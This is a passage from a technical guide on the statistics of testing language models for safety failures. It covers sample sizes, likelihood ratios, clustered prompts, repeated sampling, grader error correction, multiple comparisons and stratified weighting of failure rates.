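The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 435 prompts per model, and a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670. Kaur also gives a figure of 3,679 for the second case, which applies when the tester looks only for an improvement.

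In *PresenceBench*, 72 safety cases with a special policy and 72 without it were too few to establish whether the policy made models fail more often. The models failed in 6 cases with the policy and 1 without it. The 95% interval for this 6.9-point difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 points, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the policy had no effect. *PresenceBench* therefore treats the result as a hypothesis for further testing. If the true failure rates matched those observed, about 150 cases with the policy and 150 without it would give an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

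Comparing two models takes fewer prompts when the prompts provoke more failures. In both halving examples, the tester needs to see about 45 failures from the worse model and half as many from the better one. If the tester can find prompts on which the worse model fails 10% of the time instead of 1%, collecting those failures takes less than a tenth as many prompts. This is a strong argument for targeted probes when the aim is to choose between models.

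The saving in prompts depends on the better model also failing half as often on the harder ones. A developer might train a model to spot trick questions about paracetamol without making it better at ordinary ones, and a test made of trick questions would then show an improvement that parents asking ordinary questions never see. A large improvement on probes is worth checking with a smaller set of plain prompts, though that set may be too small to detect the improvement on its own.

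### Giving both models the same prompts

Testing both models on the same prompts usually saves more. A paired test, such as the McNemar test that OpenAI used, counts only disagreements, so the more the two models' failures overlap, the fewer prompts the tester needs. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the approximate numbers are:

| Share of the better model's failures on which the other model also fails | Prompts needed |
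|---|---|
| 1%, as expected if the failures are unrelated | 4,670 |
| 71% | 2,470 |
| 100% | 1,600 |

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) measured how much pairing reduces the number of prompts needed, using 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. For the median comparison, separate samples required 2.15 times as many prompts as a paired test. Even so, 11 of the 40 differences were too small for the leaderboard to detect with 80% power. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula in Miller's paper assumes pairing.

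Pairing, which means testing two models on the same prompts, may help less with high-risk prompts. When Lee and colleagues gave their hallucination prompts to five models, the models' scores were almost unrelated, so pairing would have done little to reduce the number of prompts needed. Pairing would probably help more when comparing two versions of the same model, because they probably share more of their failures.

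In a worked example, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed to detect a difference of three percentage points between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. The correct number is 727. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference, but Miller reduces it by only a third, which would be right for a correlation of one third. Miller concludes that new test sets should have at least 1,000 questions. That is sensible for ordinary accuracy scores, but the table shows that 1,000 high-risk prompts would be too few to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, even if the failures overlapped completely.

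Standard sample-size calculators can also mislead. In Kotawala's example, comparing accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 requires 1,028 prompts. Three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked give 515 if the user multiplies their figure for separate samples by 0.7 to allow for pairing. That figure is the size of one sample, and the adjustment should start from the total for both.

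### How far one result should change a decision

Besides a confidence bound, someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much a result should change their mind. Kaur's paper, from July 2026, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at an elevated rate $p_u$. Under the other, it fails at an acceptable rate $r p_u$, where $r$ is a fraction such as one half. After $n$ prompts with no failures, the ratio is

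$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r p_u}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the odds that the rate is elevated by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. Suppose the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%. A clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the chance of the elevated rate from 50% to about 43%. The change is small because a model with either rate would probably have passed.

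To reduce the odds to a fraction $\tau$ of what they were, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-r p_u)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

If a bad model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one fails on 0.5%, halving the odds that a model is bad takes 138 prompts without a failure. Cutting the odds to a tenth of their starting value takes 458, and cutting them to a hundredth takes 915. The same formula gives the familiar 299 prompts if $\tau$ is 0.05 and an acceptable model never fails. So 299 prompts are too few to distinguish a bad model from one that fails less often but still fails sometimes.

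Kaur derives $\tau$ from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost once the odds have fallen to $1/L$, so

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the starting odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01. The tester then needs 915 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

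The formula makes the standard of evidence explicit, but people can still disagree about its inputs. If a developer is fairly confident in its model and puts the initial probability of the 1% rate at one in ten, 478 clean prompts are enough. A regulator who starts from even odds would want the full 915. The two should agree on the initial probability before the test, because afterwards each will know which assumption gives the answer they prefer.

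### The evidential ceiling

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can change the odds with a given number of prompts. Suppose a tester can run 100,000 independent prompts and wants to tell an elevated failure rate from one half as high. If the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds that the rate is elevated. For failures that rare, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

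Kaur's most surprising finding concerns a run with one failure. The table applies it to a run of 520 prompts, with the acceptable failure rate set at half the elevated rate. Each figure is the factor by which the run's outcome changes the odds.

| Elevated rate | Failures expected at the elevated rate | No failures | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 13.7 towards acceptable | 6.8 towards acceptable |
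| 0.5% | 2.6 | 3.7 towards acceptable | 1.8 towards acceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 1.3 towards acceptable | 1.5 towards elevated |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 1.03 towards acceptable | 1.9 towards elevated |

The two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. When the elevated rate is lower than that, one failure outweighs a clean run. When it is higher, the clean run is the stronger evidence. This sounds paradoxical, but at 1% a model with the elevated rate should have failed about five times, so a single failure is a good result. The comparison concerns only how often the model fails. One reproduced failure still settles whether it can fail.

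Kaur extends the formula to red-teaming, in which people or programs adapt their attacks to a model's answers. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign instead breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than a single failure in the first case. A campaign that usually breaks unsafe models therefore provides little evidence unless acceptable models resist it much more often than unsafe ones do.

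Kaur uses these percentages as illustrations. To measure the actual percentages, a tester has to run the campaign on a model known to have the fault and on one known to be acceptable. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to the previous ones.

Kaur acknowledges that a better search method could change the ceiling, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes one that might. The method samples from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers, then corrects for how much the steering raised the probability of those answers. Estimating how often the original model would answer a given prompt harmfully therefore takes less compute, but the tester still needs prompts that represent the category.

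### Kaur's audit of eight test sets

Kaur used the same calculations to check whether eight public test sets are large enough. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, none of the sets has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Test set | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
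| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The sets do better at ruling out common failures. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate. But a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would get through all of AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, and through the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, 73% of the time.

In these calculations, the sets differ only in their number of prompts. Kaur assumed the failure rates, guided by published estimates, and applied the same rates to every set. The sets also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that a model should not refuse, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what a set of each size could detect at the assumed rates, but doesn't rank the sets by quality.

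Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and claims no novelty for it. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may have a commercial interest in arguing for more thorough testing. The formulas are easy to check, so this possible conflict of interest matters more for the choice of assumed rates than for the arithmetic.

Developers could make such checks easier by publishing the exact numbers of failures and trials. Outsiders need both to calculate any of the bounds above, but in a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both.

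### Testing many categories at once

A tester needs a full set of prompts for each category they want to make a separate claim about. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in each of 20 categories takes 299 prompts with no failures in each, or 5,980 in total. If any category's true failure rate is 1% or more, the model still has at most a 5% chance of passing all 20, so requiring a pass in every category needs no correction for multiple tests.

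That rule, however, is very hard for good models to pass. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts in every category would have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing all 5,980. If each category instead had 773 prompts and allowed three failures, the same model would pass the test about 85% of the time, but the test would need 15,460 prompts in total.

Comparing two models in many categories produces false alarms. Suppose an old and a new model are equally good in all 20 categories, and the tester compares them at the 5% level in each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

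$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Statisticians have several ways of correcting for this. All of them start from p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models are equally good. The methods differ in how small a p-value has to be before the tester declares a difference:

- The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, $m$. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%.
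- The Holm correction gives the same protection but detects more. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first that is too large.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared, which is a looser standard. The tester finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and declares the first $k$ differences.

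Suppose five categories have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.200. With no correction, the tester would declare a difference in four of them. Benjamini–Hochberg gives three, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

The best choice depends on how the result will be used. If a possible decline only leads to a second test on fresh prompts, a false alarm does little harm compared with what a missed decline may do, so Benjamini–Hochberg or even no correction is reasonable. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses Benjamini–Hochberg for this kind of exploratory work, noting that 60 uncorrected tests would produce about three false alarms by chance. A company that wants to advertise an improvement in a particular category should meet the stricter standard.

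Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the number of prompts needed. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 8,900 prompts per model in each category, up from 4,670 without the correction.

The tester must also decide which tests to correct as a group. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI models editing programs, applies the Holm correction separately to each outcome across seven models in its main experiment. Treating all the outcomes as one group would have been stricter. In *PresenceBench*, the p-value for the safety difference rises from 0.116 to 0.579 after a Holm correction across all the safety comparisons. A tester who chose the groups after seeing the results could often make a favoured result significant, so the choice of groups also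 belongs in the plan.

### Borrowing strength between categories

Few budgets stretch to thousands of prompts per category. Partial pooling makes better use of small samples by letting the results in other categories inform the estimate for each one. If a category has an observed failure rate $z_i$ and the average across categories is $\mu$, the pooled estimate is

$$\gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\mu, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_i}.$$

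Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true rates vary between categories, and $d_i$ measures how much chance affects the observed rate in category $i$. A category with few prompts has a large $d_i$, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average. The estimate for a category with many prompts stays close to its observed rate.

Suppose a tester runs 60 prompts in each of 20 categories. The average failure rate is 3%, the categories' true rates typically differ from it by about one percentage point, and the worst category has 6 failures, or 10%. Even if every category had a true rate of 3%, there would be about a 17% chance that at least one had 6 or more failures. Partial pooling reduces the estimate for the worst category from 10% to 4.2%. If the category had 60 failures in 600 prompts, the estimate would be 7.7%.

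*HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), recommends this approach for tests with fewer than 20 results each. It also argues that the approach makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary, because one model estimates all the categories together. Pooling reduces false alarms by pulling extreme results towards the average, but how well it does so depends on whether the assumed spread between categories is right.

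Pooling alone can improve estimates only slightly. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated one model's accuracy on 34 kinds of task from about 27 questions each, and compared the estimates with its known accuracy on all 9,324 questions. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points without pooling, and pulling every estimate towards a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and pooled most strongly across related tasks. Doubling the number of questions would bring roughly the same improvement.

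A tester who has older models' results on the same high-risk prompts could try this. Kawano and colleagues suggest that such methods may help even more with rare outcomes, but their two studies measured accuracy and user satisfaction, so the suggestion is untested. Their formula also needs care when a category has no failures, because calculating $d_i$ from that category's results alone gives zero. This makes $\gamma_i$ equal to 1 and turns off pooling where the data are thinnest. Luettgau and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling the counts of right and wrong answers directly.

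The main danger of pooling results across high-risk categories is that it can hide a category that really is different. A model might handle 19 medical subjects well but get children's doses wrong because of a particular gap in its training. The other 19 subjects would then pull down the estimated failure rate for children's doses, even though they are poor evidence about it. In the example above, the exact interval for 6 failures in 60 is 3.8% to 20.5%, so the data are compatible with a rate several times the pooled estimate. A tester should publish the raw count and exact interval for every high-risk category beside any pooled figure, and run fresh prompts in the categories that look worst.

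## Why the raw number of prompts overstates the evidence

Real test sets rarely meet the assumptions behind sample-size formulas. Builders write many prompts from one template, models answer the same prompt differently from one try to the next, and graders make mistakes. A test set of 500 prompts can therefore provide much less evidence than 500 independent, correctly graded ones.

### Prompts that fail together

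Suppose a tester finds one bad answer about paracetamol and writes 25 versions of the question, with different ages and products. The model will probably get many of them wrong if it tends to ignore the strength of the syrup, and nearly all of them right if it doesn't, so the tester learns less from each extra version than from a question about something new.

The intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike the results are within such a family of prompts. It is 0 if results for related prompts are no more alike than results for unrelated ones, and 1 if related prompts always pass or fail together. If a model fails on 1% of prompts overall, even a $\rho$ of 0.1 means that once one prompt in a family has failed, each of the others has about an 11% chance of failing.

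Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. For $n$ prompts in families of $m$,

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent prompts that would estimate the failure rate equally precisely. In an example from Kaur, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal count. The confidence interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect, which is about 1.8 here. The table shows effective sample sizes for a set of 500 prompts.

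| Prompts per family | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 357 | 227 | 100 |
| 10 | 263 | 135 | 50 |
| 25 | 147 | 61 | 20 |

Adding more versions of each template soon helps very little. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.1 between results on versions of the same template, 500 prompts give about as much information as 147 independent ones, and 2,000 give about as much as 183. The equivalent number of independent prompts can't exceed 200, however many versions are added. Adding 20 new templates to the 500-prompt set, with 25 versions each, doubles that number from 147 to 294.

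When families differ in size, a common shortcut is to use the average size for $m$, which works if the sizes are similar. If one template produced 91 of 100 prompts and each of the other nine is its own family, the average family has 10 prompts. Using that average gives a design effect of 1.9, but the true figure is 9.2.

Related prompts also weaken a zero-failure result, though not by the same factor. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formulas for exact intervals, which need a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. Suppose a test set has 300 prompts in 12 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1. If the prompts were independent, a language model that fails on 1% of them would have a 5% chance of passing all 300. Under the beta-binomial model, the chance is 23%. Treating the set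 as 88 independent prompts, its effective sample size, gives 41%, which is too pessimistic. To bring the chance below 5%, the tester needs 25 families, or 625 prompts.

The correlation can come from the results themselves. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which comes to about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}.$$

To get $D_c$, the tester subtracts the average score of the whole set from each score in family $c$ and adds up the differences. When related prompts score above or below average together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. But if a run has no failures, every difference is zero, and so is the standard error. The tester then has to use a correlation from an earlier run or assume a cautiously high one.

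The correlation between prompts should also be measured for the failure in question. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median but about 621 for the 95th percentile. A correlation measured on average quality scores could therefore be badly wrong for rare, severe failures.

Realistic prompts usually need less correction than prompts from templates. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Arena, a site where visitors write prompts and vote on the answers, and found that accounting for repeated prompts hardly changed the error bars, because visitors rarely reuse a prompt. That check covered only repeats of the same prompt, and several messages from one conversation or many questions about one news story would still form families of related prompts.

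Several answers to one prompt also form a family, and results become hard to interpret when a developer counts prompts but samples several answers to each. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that it judged the response harmful in four cases. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four out of 328 gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response, but what matters to users is the share of responses that are harmful. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one response was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful (0.24% to 1.2%).

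### One answer is a chance draw

Language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured this effect in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* by giving two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public safety test set. They collected five answers to each prompt and then, in a separate run, 150.

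| Model | Answers per prompt | Unsafe answers | Prompts with at least one unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 7.50% | 771 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 150 | 7.54% | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 5 | 0.63% | 84 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 150 | 0.63% | 290 |

The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, but the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe answer doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A prompt that draws an unsafe answer 1% of the time has a 5% chance of doing so at least once in five answers and a 78% chance in 150. Its average contribution to the overall rate is the same in both runs. A count of failing prompts therefore means little unless the tester also gives the number of answers per prompt.

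Keita Broadwater concluded in the earlier *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that testing with few samples substantially underestimates the risk in operation. The newer results support the narrower conclusion that five answers per prompt were enough to estimate how often the models failed on these prompts, but not to find all the prompts on which they could fail.

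Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At 0, the model should always pick the most likely next word, but the earlier study still found failures in about 5.5% of answers at that setting, compared with 7.6% at a temperature of 1. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, with five answers to each prompt at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts drew answers with different labels (refusal, partial help or full help). At temperature 0 alone, 5% to 12% of the prompts did.

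Some of this instability came from the grader. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for 154 prompts, but the grader still gave mixed labels to 9 of them.

Larsen also calculated how many answers a tester needs to label a prompt reliably. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time, three answers matched it 95.1% of the time, and ten answers 97.8%. A single answer was more reliable at low temperatures, so Larsen recommends one answer at temperature 0 and more as the temperature rises. That is reasonable for a tester who wants one label per prompt, but it suits high-risk prompts less well. A prompt that draws a dangerous answer one time in ten has a safe majority label, and extra answers only make the tester more certain of that label.

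### More prompts or more answers

To estimate an overall failure rate, adding prompts usually helps more than collecting more answers to each prompt. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), $k$ answers to one prompt provide as much information as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent answers, where $\rho$ here is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258. Its 2,400 answers, 20 to each of 120 prompts, provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

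The correlation is even higher in the Qwen results, at about 0.63 if the prompts' failure rates follow the beta-binomial model. On that assumption, the 28,470 answers in the short run provide as much evidence as about 8,000 independent answers, and the 854,100 in the long run as much as about 9,000. Collecting 30 times as many answers added only about 10% more evidence about the failure rate. Even these figures are too high, because they treat the prompts as unrelated, although AIRBench sorts them into 314 groups.

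*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) proves that one answer per prompt is best for a fixed number of answers, provided that new independent prompts are available and cost nothing extra. High-risk prompts do cost extra if an expert has to write them. If a new prompt costs $C$ times as much as generating and grading one more answer, the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

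$$\sqrt{C\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

answers per prompt. When a prompt costs 20 times as much as an answer, that is three or four answers at Qwen's correlation and about eight at the correlation in *Who Gets Named*.

Sometimes no new prompts are available. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) considers this case with 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the score, so the best plan was to use all the questions first, then use the rest of the budget for reworded versions of them.

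Collecting more answers per prompt is more useful than adding prompts when the tester wants to know which prompts can fail, either to repair the model or because users may keep trying. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of prompt and model that had produced at least one fully compliant answer. For half of them, a user would need about two tries or fewer, on average, to get such an answer.

Testers don't need to sample every prompt deeply. Broadwater and Broadwater used the five-answer results to train a small program that ranked the prompts with no failures so far. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the Qwen prompts that failed in the long run and 18.7% of the Gemma prompts that did. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well. But a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe, since about three quarters of the Qwen prompts that eventually failed were outside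 the top tenth.

### When the grader is wrong

Deep sampling also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, a prompt that never fails has a 14% chance of at least one flag in 150 answers. Some of the extra failing prompts in the longer run may be grader errors. One of the two researchers regraded 200 answers by hand and found that only 81.1% of the grader's flags were right.

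False flags do the most damage when real failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 1% of good answers (its false-positive rate). The table applies these rates to 100,000 answers.

| True failure rate | Failures flagged | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are real | Raw failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 1.09% |
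| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 1.89% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 800 | 96% | 18.8% |

At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the raw rate is about eleven times too high. At 20%, it is slightly too low, because the failures the grader misses outnumber the good answers it wrongly flags. For this grader, the two errors cancel out only at a true failure rate of 9.1%.

Realistic sets need much better graders than targeted ones because failures are rarer in them. If a grader catches 90% of failures and the true failure rate is 0.1%, it can wrongly flag at most 0.09% of good answers for at least half of its flags to be real. If the true rate is 20%, it can wrongly flag up to 22.5%. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed political bias. If that is the raw share of flagged responses, the grader's false-positive rate must be very low, because false flags count towards the total, but the grader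 could still have missed many biased responses.

A grader that misses failures also weakens the evidence from a clean run. A run of 520 prompts with no flags puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches half, the limit is 1.15%.

### Correcting the failure rate

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the raw failure rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

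$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

In the first row of the table, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the result depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the tester believes the grader's false-positive rate is 1% and it is actually 1.1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it is actually 0.9%, the corrected rate is negative. At a true rate of 20%, the same mistakes change the result by less than 0.1 percentage points. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 good answers that people have checked.

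Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty. Written for failures, the variance behind it is

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{g} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{b}}{(t-f)^2},$$

where $r$ is the raw failure rate in $n$ answers, $\theta$ the corrected rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $t$ the true-positive rate. People have labelled $g$ good and $b$ bad answers to measure $f$ and $t$. With 10,000 test answers and 1,000 labelled answers of each kind, the grader in the table gives a margin of about 1.1 points either way at a true rate of 20%. At 0.1%, the margin is about 0.7 points, seven times the rate itself. The formula also shows where to spend labels. When failures are rare, $\theta^2$ is tiny, so nearly all the labels should go to good answers.

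The denominator $t-f$, known as Youden's $J$, measures how well the grader separates good answers from bad ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking it before trusting any correction, because the variance grows as $1/J^2$. When failures are rare, most of a grader's flags can be false even if its $J$ is high. The grader in the table has a $J$ of 0.89, but at a true failure rate of 0.1%, only 8% of its flags are real. For a grader with the same $J$ that catches 89.1% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers, the figure is 47%.

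Using the same error rates for several models reduces the number of labels needed. This is valid if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, not on which model wrote it. Fiedler found that this condition clearly failed on biology questions, where one grader had a $J$ of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When the condition fails, a shared correction can produce a high-confidence result that ranks the worse model higher.

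Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that does not use the same grader error rates for different models. People grade a sample of the tested model's answers. The tester then takes the failure rate they found, adds the automated grader's flag rate on the full set, and subtracts its flag rate on the sample. Fiedler found this method more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the automated grader was poor, but it needs new human labels for each model.

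### Unusual prompts and better bounds

Targeted sets can tolerate more grading errors, but they may also produce more of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety graders with more than 6,000 human labels. The graded answers came from models under attack, for example from prompts with strings of odd characters added or prompts refined by a second model. The graders often did little better than chance, even though earlier tests had reported close agreement with people. They also sometimes made the same mistakes, so using a panel of graders does not solve the problem.

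That result probably overstates how often graders err across all answers, because people labelled only answers that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. But flagged answers determine a reported failure rate, and correcting for false flags made several attacks look much less successful. Asking the same grader again also helps little, because repeated verdicts on one answer tend to agree, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes, and so have their own design effect.

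Newer methods are designed to get more from a small number of human labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the labels to set a plausible range for each of the grader's error rates. They then find the failure rate that best fits all the human and automated labels while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This reduced the estimate's mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping the answers by the grader's confidence and treating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The typical error therefore shrank by up to about 5% and 16%, which is useful but doesn't replace a good grader.

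Their analysis also shows that a small error in the assumed false-positive rate shifts the estimate $(1-\theta)/\theta$ times as much as an equal error in the assumed true-positive rate. That is four times as much when the failure rate $\theta$ is 20% and 999 times as much when it is 0.1%.

When failures are that rare, having people check every flagged answer is often simpler. In the 0.1% example, they would read 1,089 of the 100,000 answers and confirm 90 failures. The ten failures the grader missed would be about one in 10,000 of the remaining answers, too few to find by spot checks. The tester can estimate the share missed by running the grader on targeted probes, which produce plenty of failures. Probes worded like ordinary requests are best, since a grader may miss a different share of failures when the prompts are strange.

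## Combining ordinary and high-risk prompts into one failure rate

Suppose 0.5% of the messages a chatbot receives are high-risk, including parents' questions about medicine doses. A tester randomly samples 1,000 high-risk messages and 2,000 of the remaining, ordinary messages, and a perfect grader checks the answers. The model fails on 50 of the high-risk messages and 1 of the ordinary ones.

Dividing 51 failures by 3,000 messages gives a failure rate of 1.7%. The model would fail at that rate in use only if a third of all messages were high-risk. If the tester had drawn 100 high-risk messages and 2,900 ordinary ones, the same model would have scored about 0.2%. Averages over attacks also depend on what the tester includes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), eight attack methods succeeded 68.3% of the time on average under one grading procedure, but including the same requests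 without any attack lowered the average to 62.1%.

The remedy is to treat each category as a stratum, a part of the prompt population that the tester samples separately and gives its own weight. If stratum $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of real use and the model fails on a share $\hat p_h$ of the prompts sampled from it, the estimated failure rate in use is

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h.$$

Here the weighted failure rate is 0.5% × 5% + 99.5% × 0.05%, or about 0.075%. At that rate, a million messages would produce about 750 failures, compared with 17,000 at the pooled rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of incidents by multiplying a failure rate averaged equally over 90 prompts by the expected number of queries. This prediction holds only if users' queries fail as often, on average, as those 90 prompts.

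### Where the uncertainty comes from

If $n_h$ is the number of prompts drawn from stratum $h$, the variance of the weighted estimate is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.050 percentage points in the example, and the ordinary prompts account for 99.5% of that variance. Adding 1,000 high-risk prompts would barely change the standard error, but adding 1,000 ordinary ones would cut it to about 0.041 points.

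With only one ordinary failure, the standard error is a rough guide. The exact 95% interval for 1 failure in 2,000 prompts is about 0.001% to 0.28%, so the overall rate could plausibly be from about 0.03% to 0.3%. The ordinary sample could easily have contained no failures by chance. The weighted estimate would then have been 0.025% with a standard error of only 0.003 percentage points, because the formula assigns zero variance to a stratum with no observed failures. The tester would have to add the upper bound for a zero-failure result, which is 0.15% for 2,000 prompts.

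### The best division of 3,000 prompts

The tester can choose the numbers $n_h$ to make the variance as small as possible. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a short derivation. Write the variance as $\sum_h a_h/n_h$, with $a_h = W_h^2p_h(1-p_h)$, and fix the total number of prompts. At the minimum, moving one prompt from any stratum to another must make no difference, so $a_h/n_h^2$ has to be the same in every stratum. That gives

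$$n_h \propto \sqrt{a_h} = W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman for his 1934 work, assigns more prompts to a stratum if it makes up a larger share of use or if its results vary more. For failure rates below 50%, results vary more when failures are more common.

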